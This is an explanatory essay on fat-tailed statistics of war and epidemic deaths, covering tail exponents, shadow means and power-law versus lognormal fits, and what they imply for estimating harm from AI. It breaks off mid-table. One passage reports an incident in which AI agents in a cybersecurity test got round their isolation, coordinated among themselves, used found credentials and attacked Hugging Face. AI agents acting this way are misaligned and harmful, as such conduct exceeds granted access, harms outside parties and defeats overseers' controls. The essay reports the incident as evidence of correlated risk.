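# Infinite-mean fat tails in war and pandemic deaths, and what they imply for estimates of harm from AI

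## When an average of past events cannot be trusted, and what to compute instead

Expected harm is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. Governments and insurers use it to compare hazards and to decide how much prevention is worth paying for, and they usually start from an average of past events. This works well for car accidents, because the number of deaths changes little from year to year. But for hazards where one event can do more harm than all the others combined, the average of past events is usually too low, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

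Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on extreme risk, argued that the deadliest hazards in history are of this second sort. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers wars of the last two thousand years, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers epidemics since 429 BC. In both records, large events are so common relative to small ones that the mean number of deaths looks infinite. AI has no long record of its own, so anyone estimating its expected harm has to decide whether that harm is distributed more like deaths from car accidents or deaths from wars.

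US flood insurance has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable*, the national flood program set out in 1981 to cover its own costs in the "historical average loss year". Claims averaged $553 million a year before 2004, but adding just 2004 and 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, raised the average to $1.18 billion. *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke and Nieboer, 2011) reports that the program's actuaries gave 2005 a weight of 1 percent so that it would not overwhelm the earlier years. They therefore gave little weight to the year that held most of the information about what floods can cost, although discounting an outlier is sensible with an ordinary quantity.

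### The tail exponent, and when a mean exists

The survival function of a quantity X is P(X > x), the probability that an event is larger than x. For human height it collapses almost at once beyond two metres. For a power-law tail it falls slowly, in proportion to x^(−α), so that doubling the size of an event divides its probability by 2^α no matter how large the event already is. The number α is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution,

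P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above a minimum m.

Different fields describe the same tail with different numbers. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare events, uses the shape parameter ξ = 1/α. Physicists often quote the exponent of the probability density. The density is the negative slope of the survival function, α m^α x^(−α−1), so its exponent is α + 1. The two exponents are easy to confuse because Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, writes α for the density exponent. His table gives 1.80 for the intensity of wars, which is α = 0.80 and ξ = 1.25 in the convention used here. A reader who mistook 1.80 for the tail exponent would conclude that the mean exists, although Newman's fit implies that it does not.

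| Tail exponent α | Shape parameter ξ | Density exponent | Mean of a Pareto | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 3m | infinite |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4 | 1.5m | finite |

The mean is the integral of x times the density, from m upwards. Stop the integral at some size K and, for any α other than 1, it comes to

α m^α (K^(1−α) − m^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

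When α is above 1, the term in K shrinks to zero as K grows, leaving αm/(α − 1). When α is below 1, the term in K grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. When α is exactly 1, the integral is m log(K/m), which also grows without limit, but slowly. Disasters of size 2x are 2^α times rarer than disasters of size x, but each does twice the harm. If α is below 1, 2^α is less than 2, so disasters contribute more to the mean with every doubling in size.

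Even a simple random variable can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that if U is uniform between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean.

### A worked example

Suppose disasters follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths, a somewhat heavier tail than in the main fits for wars and pandemics. A spreadsheet can generate such events by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and computing 1,000/U². Half of the events kill more than 4,000 people, and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million.

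The average of 100 such events is typically (at the median) about 350,000 deaths. For 200 events it is about 700,000, and for 1,000 about 3.5 million. The typical average keeps growing with more data, rather than settling on a value, because of the largest event. The largest of n events is roughly the size that any one event has a 1/n chance of exceeding, which is m n^(1/α), or 1,000n² in this example. Dividing by n gives its contribution to the average, 1,000n, which still grows in proportion to n.

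Averages of samples of 100 also vary enormously around the typical figure. About one in ten is below 60,000, and about one in ten is above 10 million. Newman suggests understanding an infinite mean in this way, since every actual sample has a finite average, but that average is a poor guide to the next sample. Cooke and Nieboer warn that an analyst who sees the running average climb may mistake this for a trend over time, as if disasters were getting worse. They plotted the running average of US property damage from natural disasters for 2000 to 2008, which rises, and then plotted it again with the same data in three random orders. The curves differed so much that they advise against drawing firm conclusions from any single one.

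No disaster can kill more people than are alive. If we cap the example at 8 billion deaths, so that any event that would have gone higher kills exactly 8 billion, the mean becomes finite. It equals 2√(mH) − m, where H is the cap, or about 5.7 million deaths per event. That is about sixteen times the typical average of 100 events, and about 87 percent of 100-event samples have an average below it.

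More than 98 percent of the 5.7 million comes from the largest 1 percent of events, those with more than 10 million deaths. Half of it comes from events that hit the ceiling, about one in 2,800. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) divides the mean into a visible part, below the largest event observed, and a hidden part above it. A sample average can only estimate the visible part. Getting the standard error of the average down to 10 percent of the true mean would take roughly 94,000 events in this example, while Cirillo and Taleb's list of wars has 565.

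When a tail's α is between 1 and 2, the average of past events converges, but slowly. Cooke and Nieboer write that it does not converge, but the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, as Taleb notes. Halving the error takes four times as many events when the variance is finite, about eight times as many at α = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at α = 1.1. With a few hundred events, the average at α = 1.1 is barely more reliable than it would be if the mean were infinite. An average can be trusted when α is well above 2 or the sample is very large.

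### Testing for a mean with the maximum-to-sum ratio

A simple check for an infinite mean in real data is the maximum-to-sum ratio, which is the largest of the first n events divided by the total of all n, tracked as n grows. If the events are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, the total grows in proportion to n while the largest event grows more slowly, so the ratio falls to zero. If the mean is infinite, the largest event grows about as fast as the total, and the ratio keeps fluctuating. With α = 0.5, the total is on average only about twice the largest event, whether n is a hundred or a million.

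Raising every observation to the power p before taking the ratio tests whether the pth moment exists, so p = 2 tests the variance. As a benchmark, Cirillo and Taleb's war paper shows the ratio for simulated Pareto data with α = 1.5. The ratio drops towards zero for the mean, which is finite, and stays erratic for the higher powers, whose moments are infinite. For wars and for epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb found that the ratio did not settle down even at p = 1.

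The ratio is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. When α is 1.1, the mean exists, but ten times as many events lower the ratio by only about a fifth, so it is hard to tell 1.1 from 0.9 on a plot of a short record. The plot also depends on the order in which the events arrive. A more basic problem is that the ratio for deaths must eventually go to zero, because the number of people an event can kill is limited.

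### Why a distant bound does not show in the data

War deaths have a finite maximum, so their mean must also be finite. Cirillo and Taleb accept this, and add that if war deaths really had an infinite mean, human extinction would be only a matter of time. They claim instead that the mean is *apparently* infinite.

The apparent and the true distribution differ only near the ceiling, and a record of ordinary length usually contains no events from there. In the example above, about 96 percent of samples of 100 events include none that reaches 8 billion. Such a sample would look the same if the ceiling were 80 billion, or if there were no ceiling. Any method that uses only the data will therefore miss the ceiling, and we have to know from other sources that it exists. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models of financial losses on similar grounds, because in many cases these models fit the losses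 better even though the money in the world is known to be finite.

### The shadow mean

The remedy is to estimate the tail as if there were no ceiling and then put the ceiling back before computing the mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, set out the procedure. Let L be the lower threshold, below which events do not count, and H the upper bound. Replace each death toll Y by

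φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This transformation leaves L unchanged, sends H to infinity, and barely changes the values in between until Y is a large fraction of H. With H at 8 billion and L small, a toll of 100 million becomes 100.6 million, 1 billion becomes 1.07 billion, 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, and 7.9 billion becomes 35 billion. The transformed values have no upper bound, so an unbounded power law is a legitimate model for them. In practice, the transformation changes the fit very little. For wars, it moved the estimate of ξ by about 0.005, compared with a standard error of 0.13. Its purpose is to allow results from the fitted power law to be converted back into death tolls that cannot exceed H.

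Next comes the fit. A theorem due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan says that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts w by which events exceed a high threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution, with survival function

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter from before, so α = 1/ξ. The analyst picks a threshold high enough for the approximation to hold and estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed events most probable. Because of the theorem, the analyst can ignore the small events, which may follow a different distribution.

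Finally, reverse the transformation. A transformed value Z corresponds to a toll of H − (H − L)e^(−(Z−L)/H), which never exceeds H however large Z gets. Averaging that over the fitted distribution gives a finite number. If L is also the threshold used for the fit, and k stands for ασ/H, the result is

shadow mean = L + (H − L) e^k k^α Γ(1 − α, k),

where Γ(s, k) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from k to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data. It is the mean size of events *above the threshold*. To get expected deaths per year, one still has to multiply by how often such events occur and add the smaller ones.

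For the worked example (L = 1,000, σ = 2,000, H = 8 billion), the formula gives a mean of 5.0 million, against the 5.7 million found earlier. Both calculations cap deaths at 8 billion, but they differ in how they treat the probability that the unbounded law puts above the cap. The earlier one counts every event above the cap as exactly 8 billion deaths, while the transformation spreads that probability smoothly over the range below. A third option, plain truncation, rules those events out and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives only 2.8 million. Taleb and Cirillo say that truncation produces a higher mean than their method when α is below 1, but with α, L and H held equal, it produces a lower one.

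This estimate is more trustworthy than the sample average, even though both come from the same few events, because α is much easier to estimate than the mean. For a pure Pareto, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is n divided by the sum of log(x/m) over the events, and the logarithm keeps any one disaster from dominating the result. With 100 events and a true α of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05. But an error of that size in α changes the mean a lot. With all the probability above 8 billion deaths assigned to 8 billion, α = 0.55 gives a mean of 2.8 million and α = 0.45 gives 11 million. So even data from exactly the right distribution determine the mean only to within a factor of two or so either way, which is still much better than 350,000. Estimates from real records will be less accurate, because the power law is itself a guess.

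### How the mean depends on the bound

When α is below 1 and H is far above everything else, the formula reduces to approximately

L + Γ(1 − α) (ασ)^α H^(1−α),

where Γ(1 − α) is now the ordinary gamma function, a constant once α is fixed. The shadow mean therefore grows roughly as H^(1−α). Piling the excess at H or truncating the distribution changes the constant in front and leaves the power of H alone, so this is a property of the tail and does not depend on Taleb and Cirillo's particular transformation. A tenfold increase in H multiplies the mean by about 3.2 at α = 0.5, by 2 at α = 0.7 and by 1.3 at α = 0.9. Above α = 1 the mean settles at a limit as H grows, and the exact position of a distant bound stops mattering.

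When Cirillo and Taleb raised H, the upper bound on war deaths, from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose about 9 percent, from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. They concluded that the choice of H does not matter so long as its order of magnitude is right. That is fair for deaths, because a census gives H to within a few percent. Chen and Wang caution more generally that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results. The two positions are compatible, because the reliability of the mean depends on how well the bound is known. If H is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, then at α = 0.5 the mean is uncertain by a factor of about 32, and past events cannot narrow that range when none of them came close to H.

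## Estimating the tail for wars and pandemics, and testing the estimate

### The record of wars

Cirillo and Taleb compiled their 565 wars from encyclopedias, earlier lists and websites such as Necrometrics. They included every conflict between AD 1 and 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths, counting both soldiers and civilians, and added mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's. Of the 565 events, 504 date from after 1500. Many of the early tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Historians long inferred the toll from a drop in tax census counts, but the counts would also have fallen if the rebellion left fewer officials to count people.

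Cirillo and Taleb then rescaled each toll by dividing it by the world population of its time and multiplying by 7.2 billion, the population in 2015. This changes the ranking a lot. The Second World War, which has the highest absolute toll, rises from 73 million to about 228 million. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms rise from 38 million to about 1.35 billion, because they killed almost 19 percent of the people then alive. Cirillo and Taleb rescaled mainly to match the work of the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that violence has declined. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen.

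The tail estimate hardly depends on this choice. Above a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths, the generalised Pareto fit gives ξ = 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, so α is 0.63. With the original tolls and a threshold of 25,000, ξ is 1.50. Both values are at least about four standard errors above 1, where the mean becomes infinite. However, 331 of the 565 wars lie above the 25,000 threshold, which is a large share for a model justified by a theorem about extremes, although a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the model.

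Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million rescaled deaths per war above the threshold, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. The ratio can't be stated more precisely than that. Putting the estimates printed in their preprint into the shadow-mean formula gives a lower figure, about 30.5 million, though the gap is smaller than the statistical error. Lowering ξ by one standard error, with the scale held fixed, reduces that figure to 22 million, and raising ξ by the same amount increases it to 42 million. The ratio also depends on the threshold. The reported shadow mean is 2.9 times the sample mean at a threshold of 50,000 and 1.9 times at a million.

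To test whether bad data could have produced the result, Cirillo and Taleb re-estimated ξ on 100,000 samples with up to 10 percent of the large wars removed at random, and on 100,000 bootstrap samples, which draw events from the original list with replacement. ξ was 1 or below in less than 1 percent of cases, mainly when the world wars were left out. Picking a random toll between the lowest and highest estimate for each war barely changed ξ. Restricting the data to wars after 1500 lowered it only to 1.41, or 1.47 with rescaling. These tests can't account for wars that historians never recorded, but Cirillo and Taleb argue, reasonably, that the missing wars are mostly small.

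Other datasets have similar tails. Clauset used the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which counts only battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, he reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. In his formula this is the exponent of the density, so α is 0.53. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives density exponents of 1.54, 1.63 and 1.64 for three conflict datasets. Published density exponents for battle deaths range from 1.35 to 1.74, so α is between 0.35 and 0.74. All these exponents imply an infinite mean if the power law continues without limit.

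Escalation is also a plausible mechanism for the fat tail in war deaths. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues tracked annual battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. With each further year of fighting, the annual toll had about a 10 percent chance of doubling and a 1 percent chance of growing tenfold or more. Wars between states were as likely to escalate as to subside, however large they had become. Simulated wars never grew large enough to match the historical record without escalation. Simulations that included it matched the record well, though the best one needed initial death tolls 20 times those of civil wars and two rounds of escalation per year.

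Large civil wars, by contrast, tended to de-escalate, and Clauset and colleagues conclude that their sizes do not follow the same law. Cirillo and Taleb's list pools civil wars, wars between states and massacres by governments, so a single α may understate how heavy the tail is for wars between states and overstate it for civil wars.

### The "long peace"

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "long peace". The economist Michael Spagat notes that the phrase originally referred to the absence of war between the great powers. It has since come to mean a general decline of war, which Cirillo and Taleb dispute.

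Their argument depends on the waiting times between large wars. In the unrescaled record, wars with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and wars with at least 10 million began 133 years apart. The gaps since 1500 look like those of a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate. If a war with at least 5 million deaths begins every 93 years on average, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52 percent, so such a stretch is almost no evidence that the rate has fallen.

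*No peace in our time?* objects that a larger population should produce more large wars at the same level of violence per person, so the relevant waiting times are the rescaled ones, which are much shorter. For wars with 10 million rescaled deaths, the post quotes about 37 years, and the preprint's table gives 52. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the long peace statistically significant. Seventy years without such a war would still happen by chance 15 percent of the time if the average wait is 37 years, and 26 percent of the time if it is 52.

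Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, replies that he never ignored any of this. His chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on historians who read trends into random timing, followed by a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. He places the turning point at 1945, and the case for it does not depend only on counting wars. Clauset acknowledges substantial evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, answers that the drop after 1945 is an optical illusion of the kind that follows any very large deviation. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because Cirillo and Taleb themselves write that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change. That is a weaker claim than their closing remark that humanity is "as violent as usual".

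Later tests disagree about whether war has declined. Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths and found one every 6.2 years before 1940 and one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which war sizes came from the same distribution throughout, and found that a lull at least as long and as quiet as the postwar one had a probability of 0.62. By his estimate, the lull would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant, partly because, as he says, any test with 95 wars is weak. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which covers the risk of dying in battle from 1816 to 2007, also finds no decline when it uses untransformed war sizes.

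On the other side, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, applied methods built to detect changes in heavy-tailed data. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also in the 1830s and 1994. The Poisson model also needs qualifying, because Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, found that the gaps between conflicts within the same pair of states follow a power law, so a pair's conflicts come in clusters. World totals can still look Poisson, because merging many independent sequences hides the clustering in each.

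The dispute has a limited effect on an estimate of expected harm. If large wars have become half as frequent and the distribution of their sizes hasn't changed, expected deaths per year fall by half. The statistical error in ξ alone changes the estimate by about as much.

### The record of epidemics

The epidemic data set is much smaller. Cirillo and Taleb list 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths. Their main fit uses death counts without rescaling, and only 25 of the epidemics exceed its threshold of 200,000 deaths. The list dates from April 2020 and records Covid-19 with 133,500 deaths, below the threshold.

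The fit gives ξ = 1.62, almost the same as for wars, but with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors below the estimate, ξ is 0.58 and α is 1.7, so the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that with more data from the upper tail, the mean could turn out to exist, though the variance would not. They prefer to treat the mean as infinite because of the maximum-to-sum ratio and other plots.

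They also varied every toll at random by up to 20 percent in 10,000 copies of the data, and ξ stayed above 1 each time, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This is reassuring only about misrecorded tolls. For forecasting, the relevant error is the standard error of 0.52, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of 25 large epidemics from the same distribution.

The preprint reports a shadow mean of 20.1 million, about 1.5 times the sample mean of 13.9 million for epidemics above the threshold. But the formula gives 20.1 million only with a scale of about 211,000, which Cirillo and Taleb derive from the fitted scale of 1.17 million to extend the curve to all 72 epidemics. So 20.1 million is close to a mean over all 72, and the matching sample mean is 4.9 million. With the fitted scale, the formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above the threshold, where the sample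 mean is 13.9 million. In both comparisons, the shadow mean is about four times the sample mean.

The 57 million estimate is very uncertain. With the scale held fixed, the mean falls to 14 million if ξ is one standard error lower and rises to 147 million if ξ is one standard error higher. If ξ is two standard errors lower, the mean is 3 million, which is less than the sample mean.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a larger dataset of 182 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 with known death tolls and durations. They left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended. Their fit gives ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71, and it barely changed when they moved the threshold across a fortyfold range. But they measured intensity, or deaths per year divided by world population. The third plague pandemic killed about 18.5 million people over more than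 a century, so it ranks high by total deaths but low by intensity. An α of 0.71 for intensity therefore supports a heavy tail in general but doesn't confirm the estimate of 0.62 for total deaths.

Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. At the 2000 to 2019 rate, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza once every 400 years, compared with once every 91 years at the rate around 1918. Because the rate changes this much, the current rate cannot be estimated from a list that goes back to 429 BC.

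| Source | Quantity | α | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | War deaths, rescaled | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | War deaths, original | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Clauset | Battle deaths, wars between states | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Conflict deaths, three datasets | 0.54–0.64 | 1.56–1.85 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Epidemic deaths | 0.62 | 1.62 |
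| Marani and colleagues | Epidemic intensity | 0.71 | 1.40 |

### Power law or lognormal

The most thorough criticism comes from the physicist Álvaro Corral. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he refitted the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal describes the whole list, from 1,000 deaths upwards. A pure power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths, with α = 0.34. When he raised the threshold to 360,000, α rose to 0.45, and at the highest thresholds it exceeded 1. If the data followed a true power law, α should stay constant apart from noise, whereas it should rise if they followed a lognormal. Corral calculated the rise expected from his fitted lognormal, and it closely matches the data.

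His α is lower than Cirillo and Taleb's because a pure power law has to be a straight line on log-log axes from the threshold up, while the generalised Pareto has a separate scale parameter that lets the curve bend just above the threshold.

Corral also simulated samples of 72 events from the lognormal. Their maximum-to-sum ratios did not settle, like the ratio for the real epidemics, even though a lognormal has a finite mean. A formal test selected a power law for the 21 largest real epidemics, but it also selected one for the largest events in the simulated samples, 23 of them on average. With this little data, a wide lognormal is hard to distinguish from a power law.

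He also objects to the Hill estimator, which Cirillo and Taleb plot as evidence. It averages the logarithm of each large event's ratio to the threshold. These ratios are all above 1, so the estimate of ξ is always positive and can never indicate a thin tail. The objection is correct for the plot, but the headline estimate of 1.62 comes from the generalised Pareto fit, which can give a zero or negative ξ. Even so, that fit doesn't settle the question, because a lognormal as wide as Corral's would usually also give a ξ above 1 in the same range.

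The list is also missing epidemics. Its only entry between 737 and 1485 is the Black Death, and Corral names ten Spanish epidemics that it omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps by deleting up to seven events at random, but random deletion cannot correct a list that already favors the largest epidemics. Still, the gaps may not distort the tail much, because Corral got similar fits when he kept only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000.

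War data also don't settle whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) found a power law plausible but could not reject a lognormal. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) reports that a lognormal fits best overall, while a power law can fit the largest conflicts. The escalation mechanism doesn't decide between them, because repeated multiplication by random factors is also the standard explanation for a lognormal.

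Theory gives the power law some support for epidemics. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out early, and if R is above 1, it either dies out by chance or grows until something stops it. Exactly at R = 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with α = 0.5. Corral suggests that societies may push large epidemics towards this point by taking stronger measures as deaths mount, which lowers R to about 1. He calls the model highly idealized, and superspreading could raise α above 0.5.

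The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters less for expected harm than the dispute suggests. Corral's lognormal implies about 109 million expected deaths for an epidemic that has already killed one million, although the 18 such epidemics on the list average 21 million. About half of the 109 million comes from epidemics that would kill more than the world's population. Counting each of those as 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020, lowers the figure to about 68 million. Cirillo and Taleb's power-law fit, with the same ceiling and starting point, gives about 90 million. Replacing it with this lognormal therefore lowers the estimate by about a quarter, to a figure still more than three times the historical average.

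### How the ceiling is imposed

A more damaging objection concerns the transformation that Cirillo and Taleb use to make the mean finite. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows that it concentrates probability just below the maximum death toll, the world population. With α = 0.62, half of the probability that the unbounded law assigns to tolls above the world population moves to within 5 percent of it, to pandemics that kill almost everyone. Corral sees no physical reason for this.

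He then kept α at 0.62 and the threshold at 200,000 and imposed the ceiling in other ways. These calculations start from a pure power law instead of the fitted scale, so their results can be compared with one another but not with the 57 million above. The transformation gives a mean of 26.5 million, and cutting the distribution off at the world population gives 18.3 million. An exponential decline that starts at around 1 percent of the world population gives only 2.7 million. Most of these versions begin to differ above a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1 in 100 chance of including one that large, so we cannot use the record to choose between them.

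Corral concludes that it is pointless to calculate the mean. That seems too strong, because the versions are not equally plausible. By the list's middle estimate, the Black Death killed about 35 percent of the people then alive, and a decline that starts at 1 percent would make such an event practically impossible. Anyone defending the lowest figure has to argue that medicine and public health have since lowered the ceiling, and we cannot tell from the death tolls alone whether they have.

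## Judging whether harm from AI has the same kind of tail

There has been no AI catastrophe with a death toll to count, so nobody can fit α to AI harm the way Cirillo and Taleb fitted it to wars. Records of smaller incidents don't provide the necessary data either. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, holds 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each, but the ratings are ordinal. They show that one incident is worse than another but not how many times worse, so α can't be fitted to them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), uses data on public cyber incidents to check that its loss scale is realistic, but does not treat them as evidence of how often agents cause losses.

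There is one attempt at a direct extrapolation, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which uses the frequency of "critical" AI incidents to estimate the chance that one of them kills 8 billion people within 50 years. The estimates range from zero to 0.1 percent depending on the distribution he assumed, and he called the fit tenuous and poor. Any case for a heavy tail therefore has to rest on analogy with other hazards, the way AI harm would spread, or forecasts.

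### Cyber losses and nuclear accidents

Chen and Wang give α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, citing Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). They give the same range for losses from nuclear power accidents, citing Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), and mention similar findings by Sornette and colleagues (2013). These values are close to those for wars and pandemics.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and Wang were collecting examples of infinite means. Even their list includes some thinner tails. For earthquake losses, α is between 0.6 and 1.5. For banks' operational losses, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines and is significantly below 1 in only two. A Swiss solvency document uses default α values between 1 and 2 for most large damage claims. Someone who knew only that AI is a hazardous technology could defend any α from about 0.6 to 2.

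Cyber losses are the closer comparison, since AI harm can also spread through software that many organizations share. But a single firm's loss from a hack is a poor model for a catastrophe with many victims, so events that hit several organizations are more relevant. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations. Each tenfold increase in size made an event 5 to 7 times rarer, which puts α between 0.70 and 0.85. Their extrapolation agrees with this range. They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in those five years about once in 206 years, which makes it about 41 times rarer than the largest and puts α at about 0.81.

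Size is measured here by the number of victims, because insurance limits and deductibles hide the true losses. If the loss per victim also rises with the size of the event, the tail for losses is heavier than the tail for victims. The four events in the data with known losses of roughly a billion dollars or more were all among the ten with the most victims, so the number of victims is a reasonable proxy for losses. But Henderson and colleagues conclude only that a power law is plausible, and as Corral showed for epidemics, a wide lognormal can look like a power law in a sample of this size.

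The difference between nuclear accidents and AI affects the upper bound on harm, H, more than the exponent, α. Taleb has said that he does not apply his precautionary principle to nuclear power, because a small reactor that explodes in California does no harm in Bogotá. But the reported α for nuclear losses is as low as for pandemics, so keeping harm local doesn't make the tail thin. It does lower H, which reduces the mean a great deal when α is below 1. Whether AI harm would stay local depends on how it spreads.

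### Copying, contagion and shared models

A simple model shows how spreading harm can produce a power law. Suppose harm starts at size m and grows exponentially at rate r until someone stops it, and suppose the chance of stopping it is the same in every hour, at rate λ. To exceed size x, the incident has to last longer than log(x/m)/r, so

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−λ/r).

This is a Pareto distribution with α = λ/r, which equals the time harm takes to double divided by the time responders take to stop half of the incidents still running. If harm doubles every six hours and responders stop half of the running incidents every ten hours, α is 0.6. The mean is infinite whenever harm doubles in less time than responders take to stop half of the running incidents.

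Software can copy itself quickly, so a small α is possible for AI. But the model assumes unlimited exponential growth and a constant λ, and both assumptions are fragile. Exponential growth ends when there is nothing left to infect, and responders usually try harder as an incident gets bigger, which raises λ and thins the tail.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly AI agents can coordinate. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the sequence. One agent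 posted the first message on a new message board on July 8, and more than 50 agents had posted within a few hours. Another agent found Hugging Face credentials and later devised a malicious upload that made the company's server share unrelated files, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours.

This is strong evidence of correlation. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, so the agents had similar abilities and similar reasons to join, and a method that one agent found worked for the rest. It also suggests a high r, since going from 1 participant to more than 50 takes over five doublings. We can't estimate α from it, because the figures count agents rather than harm, the count couldn't exceed the number of agents running, and one incident is only one draw from the distribution. Estimating λ would take many incidents, including those stopped within minutes, which rarely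 become public.

A different problem arises when many firms depend on the same AI models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many firms at once. In a theoretical paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show that when agents share a model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are. Their parameters are illustrative, but simple arithmetic also shows the effect.

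If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each year, and nearly always fewer than twenty. If the agents instead share a model and all fail together when a certain flaw appears in it, and the flaw has a 1 percent chance of appearing each year, the average is still ten failures a year. But on average all 1,000 agents fail in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. A twenty-year record then has an 82 percent chance of showing no failures.

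In the second case, the past average is useless even though there is no power law, because the probability is concentrated at the maximum and α doesn't apply. Contagion can have the same result. Outbreak sizes follow a power law only when R is near 1. When R is well above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or spreads to a large share of the systems it can reach. So the mechanisms that people cite for a heavy tail in AI harm are at least as good a reason to expect this kind of concentration.

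Trout and colleagues also see the worst AI incidents becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. This is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the worst incident on record gets worse as incidents accumulate, whether or not the tail is heavy. They report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled, the record would typically double with α = 2 and grow about eightfold with α = 0.65. Distinguishing between these cases would require data on the size of the losses and the number of incidents.

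### Exponents implied by forecasts

Forecasts of extreme outcomes contain an implicit exponent. If deaths follow a power law from 10 percent of the world population up to all of it, the probability falls by a factor of 10^α over that range, so

α = log10[P(at least 10% die) / P(all die)].

The formula counts every event that would have exceeded the world population as one that kills everyone.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked for both probabilities. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The median forecasts for AI give these exponents:

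| Group and horizon | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
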